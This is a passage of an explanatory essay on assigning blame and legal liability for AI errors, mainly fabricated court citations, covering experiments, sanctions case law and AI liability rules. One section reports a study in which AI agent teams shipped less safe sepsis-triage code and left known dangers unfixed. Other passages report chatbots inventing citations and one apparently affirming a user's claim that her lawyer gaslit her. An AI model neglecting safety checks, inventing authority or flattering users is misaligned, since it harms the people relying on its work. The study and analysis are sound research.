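There are also theoretical reasons to expect rank to affect who is blamed. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible*, argue that philosophers' accounts of blame often assume everyone is equal, when in practice blame can enforce a social hierarchy. Their paper is mainly about gender and robots and doesn't include an experiment, so it gives a reason to test the idea but isn't evidence for it.

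A suitable experiment could use a court brief with one non-existent citation. Half the participants would read that a first-year lawyer had used an AI tool, and half that a partner had. In each half, some would read that the lawyer had chosen the tool and had a week to check its output. The rest would read that the firm had required the tool and allowed one hour for checking.

The three tests of consistency predict different results. If people apply the same rule to everyone, their ratings should not depend on the lawyer's seniority or on whether the firm imposed the tool and the deadline. If they expect more of senior people, they should blame the partner more in either case. If they judge by control, they should blame either lawyer less when the firm imposed the tool and the deadline. The story has to state how much control the lawyer had, because readers might otherwise assume that a partner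 had more.

Participants should rate blame and choose a sanction separately, since judges sometimes find a breach without imposing a fine. Some participants should also assess a junior lawyer and a partner who worked on the same brief, in case the results differ, as they did for scientific retractions.

An experiment like this would need about 800 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-standard-deviation effect of rank. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between the effects of rank under the two deadlines, it would need about 3,100 participants, more than any of the blame experiments described here included.

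### Does naming a responsible person change behaviour?

Institutions assign responsibility partly to make people more careful. Some evidence suggests that people behave worse when they act through a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. They asked for more cheating when they could do so without telling the machine exactly what to do.

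A manager who gives an AI system only a target, such as a number of cases to close by Friday, may similarly benefit from dishonest work without having asked for it. A rule that punishes only explicit instructions would give managers more reason to delegate this way. But Köbis and colleagues studied how people gave instructions and did not test whether a named person behaves better.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested something closer to that, though with AI agents instead of people. In their main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient. Catching 95% would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

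An agent working alone usually produced a safer program than a team of one manager and eight coders using the same model. Averaged over five Claude models, the single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of sepsis cases. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix a danger they had found, apparently because each kept to its own part of the work. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people.

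Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. When the manager named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, the share of cases caught rose by 26 points compared with the ordinary team. Adding a written safety document raised the gain to 32 points. Making every coder personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did peer review or a rule that coders must report concerns to the manager.

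The successful safety lead was a coder, not the manager. The arrangement seems to have helped because it gave one agent both the job of checking the whole program and the power to fix it. This supports the control test more than the idea that responsibility should rise with rank. It also suggests that making everyone who signs a brief equally responsible is risky if each signer can assume that another has read it.

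The result may not apply directly to offices. An AI agent has no salary or career to lose, so the safety lead's success does not show that the threat of punishment works. The agents may have followed a clearer instruction. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, naming a lead alone helped less consistently, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. The language model that judged whether agents had ignored problems also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgement.

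Law firms could run a version of this experiment with people by randomly choosing some briefs for which one named person must open every cited case and may stop the filing, then comparing their error rate with that of briefs checked in the usual way. From 2027, California's SB 574 will require a responsible lawyer to verify each citation, but it does not guarantee that lawyer the authority or time to delay the filing.

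### What professionals expect

Surveys of professionals show little agreement about who should answer for AI errors. *Radiologist burnout* cites an older survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility between the radiologist and the manufacturer. The first answer is a prediction and the second a preference, so they do not directly conflict.

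*Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four surveys of doctors who perform colonoscopies, with 275 respondents in total, and estimated that 38% were concerned about a lack of accountability when AI causes a misdiagnosis. Results from the individual surveys ranged from 12% to 85%, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 9% to 73%, so the combined figure is very weak evidence about doctors in general.

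Seniority does not seem to explain that range. Two of the surveys covered British doctors with similar proportions of senior staff, yet 85% were concerned in one and 19% in the other. In the less worried group, 77% were familiar with AI, compared with 28% in the more worried group. Familiarity may reduce concern, but two surveys cannot establish this. Both surveys also measured worry, and a doctor who isn't worried may still think that the manufacturer, the hospital or a supervisor should pay.

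These surveys cover only medicine, where the risk of injuring a patient makes liability an obvious concern. A trainee accountant or a junior lawyer could have different expectations, particularly if their employer requires them to use AI.

### From online ratings to judges and employers

Online participants most resemble real decision-makers when they act as jurors, because American juries decide whether a doctor was negligent. But real jurors hear competing witnesses and discuss the case together. Judges, not juries, imposed the sanctions for false citations, and unlike Carro and Lagnado's participants, they could not assign part of the blame to software.

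Tacconelli and colleagues provide some evidence on how well laypeople's ratings predict experts'. They gave their chemotherapy story to 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts in negligence cases. Like the American laypeople, the doctors rated a colleague who accepted standard advice higher than one who rejected it (6.03 versus 5.31). But across all versions of the story, they rated the colleague about 0.67 points higher than the Americans did. German laypeople were slightly harsher than the Americans, so nationality probably does not explain the doctors' leniency.

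This suggests that online experiments are better at predicting which facts will make a decision-maker harsher than how harsh the decision-maker will be. Professional regulators' panels often include members of the profession they regulate, so they might agree with the public about what makes an error worse but still impose lighter penalties. The German doctors came from university hospitals and read a single story about a dose of chemotherapy, so this concern needs testing with lawyers and accountants.

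The experiments also leave out facts that mattered a great deal in real cases. Participants usually learn what happened from a short, reliable description, whereas judges had to work it out from people who sometimes lied, and often punished the lies more than the original mistake. A study limited to who caused an error would not have predicted that Renfer would fare much worse than the public defender who admitted her errors.

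Employers are harder to predict than judges. They know the people involved, may want to keep a valuable partner or client, and sometimes chose the AI tool themselves. The bank-loan experiments are the closest match to an employer's situation, because in them an internal investigation had found a mistake but not who made it. If managers think like those participants, an employee who worked with an AI system will start an investigation at a disadvantage compared with one who worked with a colleague.

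The wording of an internal report could also affect whom managers blame. People blamed Brown less when the story included a developer or described the parts of the AI system. A manager who reads only that "user error" (Amazon's phrase) caused an outage may therefore blame the engineer more than a manager who also reads about the tool and the people who set its permissions.

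## Arguments about where responsibility should fall

Experiments can show whom people tend to blame, but not whom an institution ought to hold responsible. Four answers have serious defenders: the person who signs, the supervisor and the organisation, whoever had the most control and training, and the maker of the tool.

### The person who signs

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) supports punishing only the signatory. Ray LeFlore signed court papers accusing his opponents of forgery without properly investigating the claim. A trial judge imposed a $100,000 sanction, half of it on LeFlore's law firm. The Supreme Court voted eight to one to remove the firm's half, because Rule 11 then allowed sanctions only against "the person who signed" or the client.

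Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a signer cannot leave the checking to "some trusted subordinate, or to one of his partners". He thought the point of the rule was to tell lawyers that checking is not a "team effort", and that they would take more care if they knew the whole penalty would fall on them. Holding the signer responsible also saves the judge from having to work out who typed or pasted what.

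The main objection is that the signatory may have had little to do with the error. *Reasonable or Overreach?* (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025) describes an Arizona case in which a contract lawyer prepared a brief with many false citations, apparently from AI. The lawyer who reviewed and signed it lost her permission to appear in the case. She also had to send the order to every judge handling her other cases, and to write to three judges whose names appeared on fictitious decisions.

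*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains how people can unfairly blame a human operator for an automated system's failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, but Airbus had already begun replacing those sensors on other planes of the same model.

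Elish's theory predicts that blame will fall on the "nearest human operator", whatever their rank. In an office, that operator will often be a junior, because juniors do more of the drafting. In an American aircraft, it is the pilot in command, whom federal rules make directly responsible for the flight.

Blame does not always fall on junior staff. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had months to trace it before the story became public. A slow inquiry may therefore protect junior staff better than a quick one.

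Defenders of the signature rule can reply that a signatory, unlike those technicians, can look up every case and refuse to sign until someone produces it. That is a good answer for a partner, but it works for a junior only if the firm will let them hold up a filing without harm to their career.

### The supervisor and the organisation

Justice Thurgood Marshall, the only dissenter in *Pavelic*, thought judges should be able to punish the firm too, because doing so might encourage it to monitor its lawyers. The current Rule 11, which EDRM reproduces, is closer to Marshall's view and normally makes the firm share responsibility.

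Supervisors and firms set the deadlines, buy the tools and decide who checks what, so a firm can improve all of its briefs, while a careful junior can improve only one. Himmelreich (2023), in *Difference-making and the control relation that grounds responsibility in hierarchical groups*, argues that superiors can be responsible for what their subordinates do, sometimes more so than the subordinates. He opens with the last person shot at the Berlin Wall, a killing for which courts later convicted party leaders as well as soldiers.

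It is hard to decide which senior person to hold responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands, where many officials contribute to a decision in different ways and it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. He rejected the easy solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the group as a whole.

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that leaders who publicly "take responsibility" usually suffer little, and that the search for others who were responsible often stops once they do. If only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused. His theory predicts that no rank will reliably bear the blame, and that a senior person may accept it in name while what each person did stays hidden.

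Thompson criticises the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for writing that "information was not shared" without identifying who failed to share it. Deloitte's apology for its Australian report had the same defect.

Thompson proposes naming particular people in advance to oversee how the organisation works. They would answer for neglecting that job, even when many others contributed to the failure. They could not excuse themselves by saying they did not foresee a subordinate's exact mistake, because competent officials should expect common kinds of error. Invented citations have been a common kind since 2023, so a partner who has never asked how juniors find their cases has a poor excuse. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson adds that an executive's neglect can be a main cause of a failure even if workers contributed more to it.

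Blame and payment can also fall on different people. *The Problem of Many Hands* (Thompson, 2004) argues that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a larger share of the compensation. A court could therefore find a partner most at fault and still make the firm pay the opponent's costs.

### Control and training

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine gives the operator control by explaining what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

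Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adjusts itself to the traffic in a building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale. Matthias sees a responsibility gap wherever nobody has enough control over a machine's action to deserve the blame for it.

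On this theory, an institution that blames anyone of any rank for such an action treats that person unjustly. Matthias was writing about what would be fair, so the theory does not predict that institutions will leave an error unpunished.

Fabricated citations mostly fall outside the responsibility gap, because a lawyer who asks a chatbot for cases can look them up. Matthias considers having a human expert verify a machine's output, but rejects the idea for his example of a cancer-detection system, which is meant for places without an expert. The gap is a more serious possibility when a machine works too fast for anyone to supervise, as a coding agent may, although someone still chose the agent's permissions.

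The control principle supports leniency towards learners. A trainee who has never heard that chatbots invent cases has less control over the result than a partner who has read the warnings, even if both type the same prompt.

Critics can fairly answer that a trainee's false citation wastes as much of the opponent's time as a partner's does, and that looking up a case takes little training. The principle could also reward senior people, such as Thomas Fleming in *Cassata*, for staying ignorant of AI.

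An institution can meet both objections by giving everyone the same duty to check and varying the penalty. It should consider what each person could easily have found out as well as what they knew. The court in *In re Martin*, a 2025 bankruptcy case that Artigliere and Hamilton discuss, imposed a $5,500 fine for a brief with fabricated authorities and ordered both the lawyer and a senior partner to take a course on AI. The course alone might be enough for a trainee's first mistake.

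### The tool's maker

A language model's maker is the only party that can reduce errors for every user, including careless ones. Restrepo and colleagues argue that fabrication is a foreseeable result of how language models work, so a claim against the maker "may become a viable theory". They point to *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court let claims about an algorithm's design go ahead.

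But if the maker can foresee invented citations, so can a lawyer who has read the warnings. Restrepo and colleagues accept this and conclude that lawyers remain fully responsible for what they file. Lawyers might also check less if they expected the maker to pay.

The maker's share of responsibility does not have to reduce the lawyer's. A court could hold the maker responsible for a misleading product and the lawyer for failing to look up the cases. Matthias is generally reluctant to blame manufacturers, but allows that they may be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers. The argument for holding the maker responsible is strongest against a company that markets its product as a reliable legal research tool, and weaker against one whose general chatbot warns users to check its answers.

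### What each check adds

Whether to punish the drafter, the supervisor or the firm depends partly on how much each can do to stop an error. If an AI tool supplies 20 citations per brief and 5% of its citations are false, 100 briefs will contain an average of 100 false citations. If the drafter catches 90% of them, 10 remain. If the supervisor independently catches 70% of those, three remain.

| Drafter | Supervisor | False citations left per brief | Briefs with at least one |
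|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% | Catches 70% | 0.03 | 3% |
| Catches 90% | Reads only for style | 0.1 | 10% |
| Trusts the tool | Catches 70% | 0.3 | 26% |
| Trusts the tool | Trusts the drafter | 1 | 64% |

The last column assumes that one false citation does not make another more likely. *Johnson v. Dunn* resembles the bottom row because nobody checked the added citations.

The supervisor's check removes an average of 0.7 false citations from a brief the drafter has not checked, but only 0.07 from one the drafter has. If the check takes $900 worth of time, each false citation removed costs about $1,300 when the drafter has not checked and nearly $13,000 when the drafter has. A supervisor should therefore find out whether the drafter has checked the brief before checking it again. Asking the drafter for a copy of every cited case is a quick way to find out.

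If the drafter relies on the supervisor and starts catching fewer than two-thirds of the false citations, more will reach the court than if a careful drafter had worked alone. The 0.03 figure is also too low if both people tend to miss the same convincing fakes.

### When a fine deters

Suppose that skipping the check saves the drafter $900 worth of time. A $3,000 fine will deter the drafter by itself only if the chance of being fined exceeds 30%, because 30% of $3,000 is $900. Artigliere and Hamilton list fines in earlier AI cases ranging from $500 to $5,500. The chance would have to exceed about 16% for a $5,500 fine and 90% for a $1,000 fine. A $500 fine would be less than the saving even if it were certain.

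The real chance of having to pay is probably below 30%. If nobody checks, 64% of briefs in this example contain a false citation. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers that Vaquill AI counted, only 27% listed a sum of money. Even if every false citation led to an entry in that database, the chance of having to pay would be about 17%, and the fine would have to exceed $5,200 to deter lawyers from skipping the check by itself. Many errors go unnoticed, so the fine needed is higher. Most lawyers presumably check for other reasons, including pride in their work and fear of embarrassment.

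Good supervision can weaken the effect of a fine on the drafter. If the supervisor catches 70% of false citations, an unchecked draft has only a 26% chance of reaching the court with a false citation in it. A $3,000 fine could not by itself deter the drafter from skipping the check, even if the court punished every such filing. The supervisor has to add other consequences, such as sending the draft back or raising the matter at the drafter's next review.

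These figures favour different penalties for different people:

- **The drafter.** The drafter's check removes the most errors, so a fine makes sense if the drafter had the time and a database. If the firm allowed one hour for the whole brief, the firm keeps the $900, and a fine on the junior does not buy any more time.
- **The supervisor.** A modest fine can be enough to make a supervisor ask for copies. If asking takes $50 worth of time and nobody has checked the brief, a 17% chance of a $1,000 fine costs $170 on average.
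- **The firm.** A firm that files 100 unchecked briefs a year saves $90,000 and, at a 17% chance each, pays about $52,000 in $3,000 fines. It would still come out ahead. A payment like the $31,100 in *Lacey* changes the calculation, because it outweighs the saving once the chance of paying passes 3%.

### The dispute over harsh public sanctions

Ralph Artigliere, a retired judge, and William Hamilton, a law professor, think Judge Manasco was too harsh on the three lawyers she sanctioned in *Johnson v. Dunn*. The motions were routine, the false citations did not misstate the law, and the opponents lost little except the time they spent finding the errors. Two of the three lawyers did not know that anyone had used AI. The court in *Martin* had been much milder five days earlier. In *Lacey*, Judge Wilner did not name the individual lawyers, writing that "Justice would not be served by piling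 on them".

Artigliere and Hamilton want judges to rate four things as high, medium or low: the harm, each lawyer's culpability, how quickly and fully the lawyers put things right, and the need for deterrence. Low ratings would lead to corrections, costs or training. Judges would reserve removal and bar referrals for cases with high ratings. They also suggest that opponents who find a false citation should often telephone the other side before telling the court. They quote Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, who sees "an overreaction by a lot of judges" and compares missing an AI error with missing a first-year lawyer's mistake.

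Manasco had answered much of this in her order. According to the ABA Journal, she argued that fines were not deterring lawyers and wrote that fabricating legal authority "demands substantially greater accountability" than earlier courts had required. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Court Turns Up the Heat on Attorneys Using ChatGPT for Research* also quotes her view that fines do not reflect such an "extreme dereliction of professional responsibility". That argument holds that a penalty should match the seriousness of the wrong, whether or not it deters lawyers.

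The number of cases is weak evidence that fines fail, and further cases would be equally weak evidence against Manasco's approach. In 2026 she handled a case involving another Alabama lawyer, Joshua Watkins, that led to $47,000 in sanctions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026). She found that Watkins had repeatedly and intentionally misled her, so we can learn little from his case about how severe penalties affect honest but careless lawyers.

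The deterrence example partly supports Manasco. If the chance of a fine is low, only a large penalty will outweigh the saving, and losing a major client's case costs far more than $3,000. But modest fines would be enough if courts raised that chance. If they ran every filing through citation-checking software and always fined the drafter for a false citation, an unchecked brief would cost $1,900 in fines on average, more than twice the saving.

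Severe penalties have also caused problems in the past. The 1983 version of Rule 11 required judges to impose a sanction for every violation. The New York City Bar Association (2023) quotes a scholar as saying that most commentators came to see the rule as "a tool of abuse", and its drafters revised it in 1993. If a false citation can end an opponent's career, some lawyers will use even trivial citation errors to attack opponents.

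Artigliere and Hamilton's argument about harm is the least convincing part of their case. The harm in *Johnson* was small because the opponents looked up the citations. Reducing the penalty for that reason would give the lawyers credit for their opponents' checking. Artigliere and Hamilton also point out that reported cases are few compared with the millions of documents filed each year, but the count of reported cases leaves out false citations that nobody noticed.

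They are more persuasive about treating the three lawyers differently. William Cranford, who had trusted a partner's additions, received the same sanctions as Matthew Reeves, the partner who had used ChatGPT. The case for leniency towards the practice leader, William Lunsford, is weaker. The Daily Journal reports that his team usually reused material from similar cases, apparently without verifying it, and he had the authority to change that practice.

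Cranford's heavy penalty may still do some good by giving other lawyers a reason to check what a partner adds to their drafts. They would have a stronger reason if their firms also promised not to punish them for asking.

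## Liability law when AI systems do more of the work

A sanction punishes a breach of duty, whereas liability determines who must compensate a person who was harmed, and one can arise without the other. The lawyers in *Mata* paid a $5,000 penalty, but Judge Castel dismissed Roberto Mata's lawsuit because Mata had sued too late. Honest research would probably not have saved the claim, so Mata would struggle to show that the invented cases harmed him. The plaintiff in *LeDoux* has a stronger complaint against the lawyer who helped prepare the expert reports, because the false citations in those reports ended the case.

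An injured person can base a claim on several legal theories, and a worker's rank matters under only some of them.

| Basis of the claim | What the claimant must show | Does the worker's rank matter? | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional negligence | Careless work that caused a loss | Yes, it helps to set the standard of care | The firm or its insurer |
| Vicarious liability | A wrong that an employee committed at work | No | The employer or its insurer |
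| Non-delegable duty | Harm that the organisation had a duty to prevent | No | The organisation, which may recover some of it from a supplier |
| Agency | That one party acted on another's behalf | Only as evidence of authority to act | Either party, or both |
| Product liability | That a defective product caused a kind of harm the law covers | No | The maker or importer, or its insurer |

### Negligence claims against professionals

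A client who sues a lawyer for negligence must prove a breach of duty, a loss, and a causal link between them. Restrepo and colleagues count a dismissed case, a lost claim, and extra legal costs among the possible losses.

How a court treats causation can determine whether a client recovers anything. Suppose a client had a 40% chance of winning £100,000 but lost that chance when a judge threw out a brief full of invented cases. An English court could value the lost chance at £40,000. Many American courts would award nothing, because the client must show that they would more likely than not have won.

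English law generally judges professionals by the post they hold, not by their personal experience. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, then asked a more senior doctor to check it. The senior doctor missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal held that inexperience was no defence, but that the junior had met his duty by asking for the check. It found the senior doctor negligent. The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the mistake had caused the baby's injury.

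A trainee could make a similar argument if they told a partner that a chatbot supplied the cases and asked the partner to check them, but not if they hid the use of AI. The argument would be weaker than the junior doctor's, because looking up a case takes little skill.

In its July 2026 legal statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) says professionals may be negligent for *not* using AI if a reasonable professional "of a comparable rank/specialism" would have used it (quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*). An example is a solicitor who never suggests an AI tool to a client with a huge number of documents to review. The statement is not binding, but the taskforce says English judges have directly adopted some of its earlier statements.

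Professionals may also be negligent if they fail to investigate a new system before using it for clients or to oversee its output. A firm's senior people usually choose its systems, so a claim about a badly chosen tool is more likely to concern their decisions than a trainee's. Gatehouse Chambers' *The ghost in the machine* argues that a partner who fails to verify a junior's AI-written submission will almost certainly fall below the required standard, and predicts more claims about poor supervision of technology.

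In medicine, Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that the *Bolam* test still applies. Under that test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. Doctors may not yet have a settled practice for a new AI tool, which makes the test harder to apply.

### Employers and organisations

An injured person usually prefers to sue the employer, which has more money than the employee. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes that vicarious liability works the same way when an employee's wrong involves AI. It makes no difference to the claimant whether the employee was a trainee or a department head.

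A claimant cannot rely on vicarious liability if the AI system failed and no employee did anything wrong, but can sometimes rely on a non-delegable duty. Hospitals have such a duty to treat patients safely, and employers have one to provide a safe system of work. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UKJT thinks an organisation with this kind of duty is likely to be liable for harm an AI system causes, even if the organisation was not negligent in allowing the system's use.

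Mills & Reeve describe the taskforce's example of a National Health Service trust that uses a faulty diagnostic tool. The trust cannot avoid a patient's claim by blaming the developer, but it can seek a contribution from the developer. The patient therefore doesn't have to work out whether a junior doctor, a manager or a software company made the mistake.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that an organisation can be liable for what its chatbot tells a customer, even when no employee takes part in the conversation. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88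 in damages.

The tribunal did not need to identify who had set up the chatbot or failed to test it. Its decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and Legal Futures notes that no English court has yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement on a company's behalf.

### What insurers pay for

Professional firms usually have insurance against negligence claims, so insurers pay much of the compensation. Because these policies commonly exclude fines, a junior lawyer might have to pay a $3,000 court fine personally while an insurer pays the client $300,000.

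Insurance can also discourage the candour that judges reward. Liability policies often forbid policyholders from admitting liability without the insurer's consent. A lawyer can still withdraw a false citation immediately, but a firm may hesitate to tell a client who was at fault for the error.

An employer or its insurer can sometimes recover compensation it has paid from the employee who caused the harm. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer compensated the father, and the House of Lords let it recover the money from the son in the company's name. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims against employees who were merely careless. That agreement protects junior staff, who could least afford to pay, better than the law does.

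Older insurance policies may not clearly cover AI errors. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises companies to review their product, cyber and technology policies for exclusions and for coverage of newer risks, such as corrupted data. If an insurer refuses to cover unsupervised agents, or charges much more to cover them, a firm's managers have a direct reason to add supervision.

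### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software supplier can be liable as its customers' agent. It is separate from *Hill v. Workday*, in which a lawyer filed a false citation. Derek Mobley says that Workday's AI tools, which many employers use to screen job applicants, discriminated against him. Workday was not the employer, but the court found it plausible that employers had delegated their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, according to Akin's *Court allows discrimination claims against AI hiring tool to proceed*.

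In 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants that they could join his age discrimination claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the critical issue for her was whether the system had a disparate impact on applicants over 40, meaning it disadvantaged them more than others. A disparate impact claim does not require proof that anyone meant to discriminate.

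Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law did not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin rejected that argument. In June she dismissed part of the case but kept claims under California law, partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

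If Mobley wins, a supplier could be liable for decisions its customers handed to its software, whatever the rank of the recruiter who accepted the results. But his argument depends on discrimination laws that cover employers' agents, so it would not automatically help someone suing over a false citation or a deleted file.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it easier to sue the makers of AI systems. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that cause certain kinds of harm. According to a recital reproduced by Lexaris, this includes cloud software, and AI providers count as manufacturers. The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. They exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

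A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its instructions, its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software or updates that the manufacturer still controls. These rules partly address Matthias's worry about the elevator that changed its own settings, because the manufacturer may have to compensate injured people even if nobody deserves blame.

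The directive also helps claimants who can't see inside an AI system. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If the technical details make proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect when the claimant shows that one is likely, though the company may rebut this presumption.

A manufacturer owes the same compensation for a defective product even if a user's carelessness contributed to someone else's injury. If a defective diagnostic tool and an inattentive doctor together injure a patient, the patient can recover the full loss from the manufacturer, whether the doctor was a trainee or the head of the hospital. Compensation can fall if the injured person was also at fault.

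The directive does not cover most of the errors in courts and offices. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. This excludes the financial loss of a client who loses a lawsuit because of an invented case, and any claim by a company whose accounts an AI agent deletes.

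Information is not a product either. A chatbot's maker could argue that a false answer is only information, and an injured user could reply that the defect lies in the software that generated it. Courts will have to decide which argument to accept.

A directive binds governments, so each country must turn it into national law. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October, but Austria had no government bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). People injured in a country that misses the deadline may be unable to use the new rules against a private company until that country passes its law.

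### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people whose claims depend on fault. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI. Fines under the Act go to the authorities, so an injured person still needs another legal basis for compensation.

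Liability law has another gap around testing. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute says several members of parliament thought people and businesses were not fully protected when companies ran harmful experiments. The product liability directive may not help, since a company can escape liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

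### England, California and Congress

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, is reviewing their narrow rules on strict product liability. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a developer, a deployer or both are "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The makers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable for uses that nobody could have foreseen or that their customers tested poorly.

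The taskforce did not think that opaque systems required a new law. According to Mishcon de Reya, if several parties breached their duties, it may be enough to show that each materially contributed to the same harm. That could help when a developer, a supervisor and a junior all played a part and nobody can establish whose mistake was decisive.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the system "autonomously caused" the harm. The law, Civil Code section 1714.46, still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A junior engineer therefore can't simply blame the agent, but can offer evidence that a manager gave it too much access. AB 316 does not create strict liability, because the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

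Two US Senate bills introduced in 2025 would divide responsibility differently. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some claims when a doctor, lawyer or other professional used an AI tool, if the developer had published certain information about the model. Professionals would still owe their clients a duty of care. Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026, and both will lapse if they haven't passed when the new Congress begins in January.

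The RISE Act would suit fabricated citations better than diagnostic errors, because a doctor may have no independent way to check what a system has detected in a scan.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The American insurer Nippon Life is trying to make ChatGPT's developer pay for a user's lawsuits. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon Life in January 2024. According to the insurer's complaint, she later asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer had "gaslit" her by saying that she could not reopen the case, and it answered that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write her court papers, one of which contained a fabricated citation.

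ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) reports that Nippon Life puts the cost of responding at about $300,000. Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 for interfering with the settlement, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence. OpenAI replied that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself and that her arguments were "a question of her actions" (The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*). It also pointed out that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice.

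The parties disagree about whether software can have the knowledge or intent that some of these claims require. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot knowingly induce anyone to break an agreement. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and allegedly knew of the conversations through its monitoring. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's legal help while denying that it can give legal advice.

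That criticism is only partly fair, because a tool can draft a useful document without intending anything. OpenAI's position is weaker on whether it designed the tool carefully, which does not depend on whether the software intends anything. Some Stanford commentators see the dispute as really about product liability. But American product liability law often excludes purely financial losses, such as legal fees, so a claim on that basis would also be difficult.

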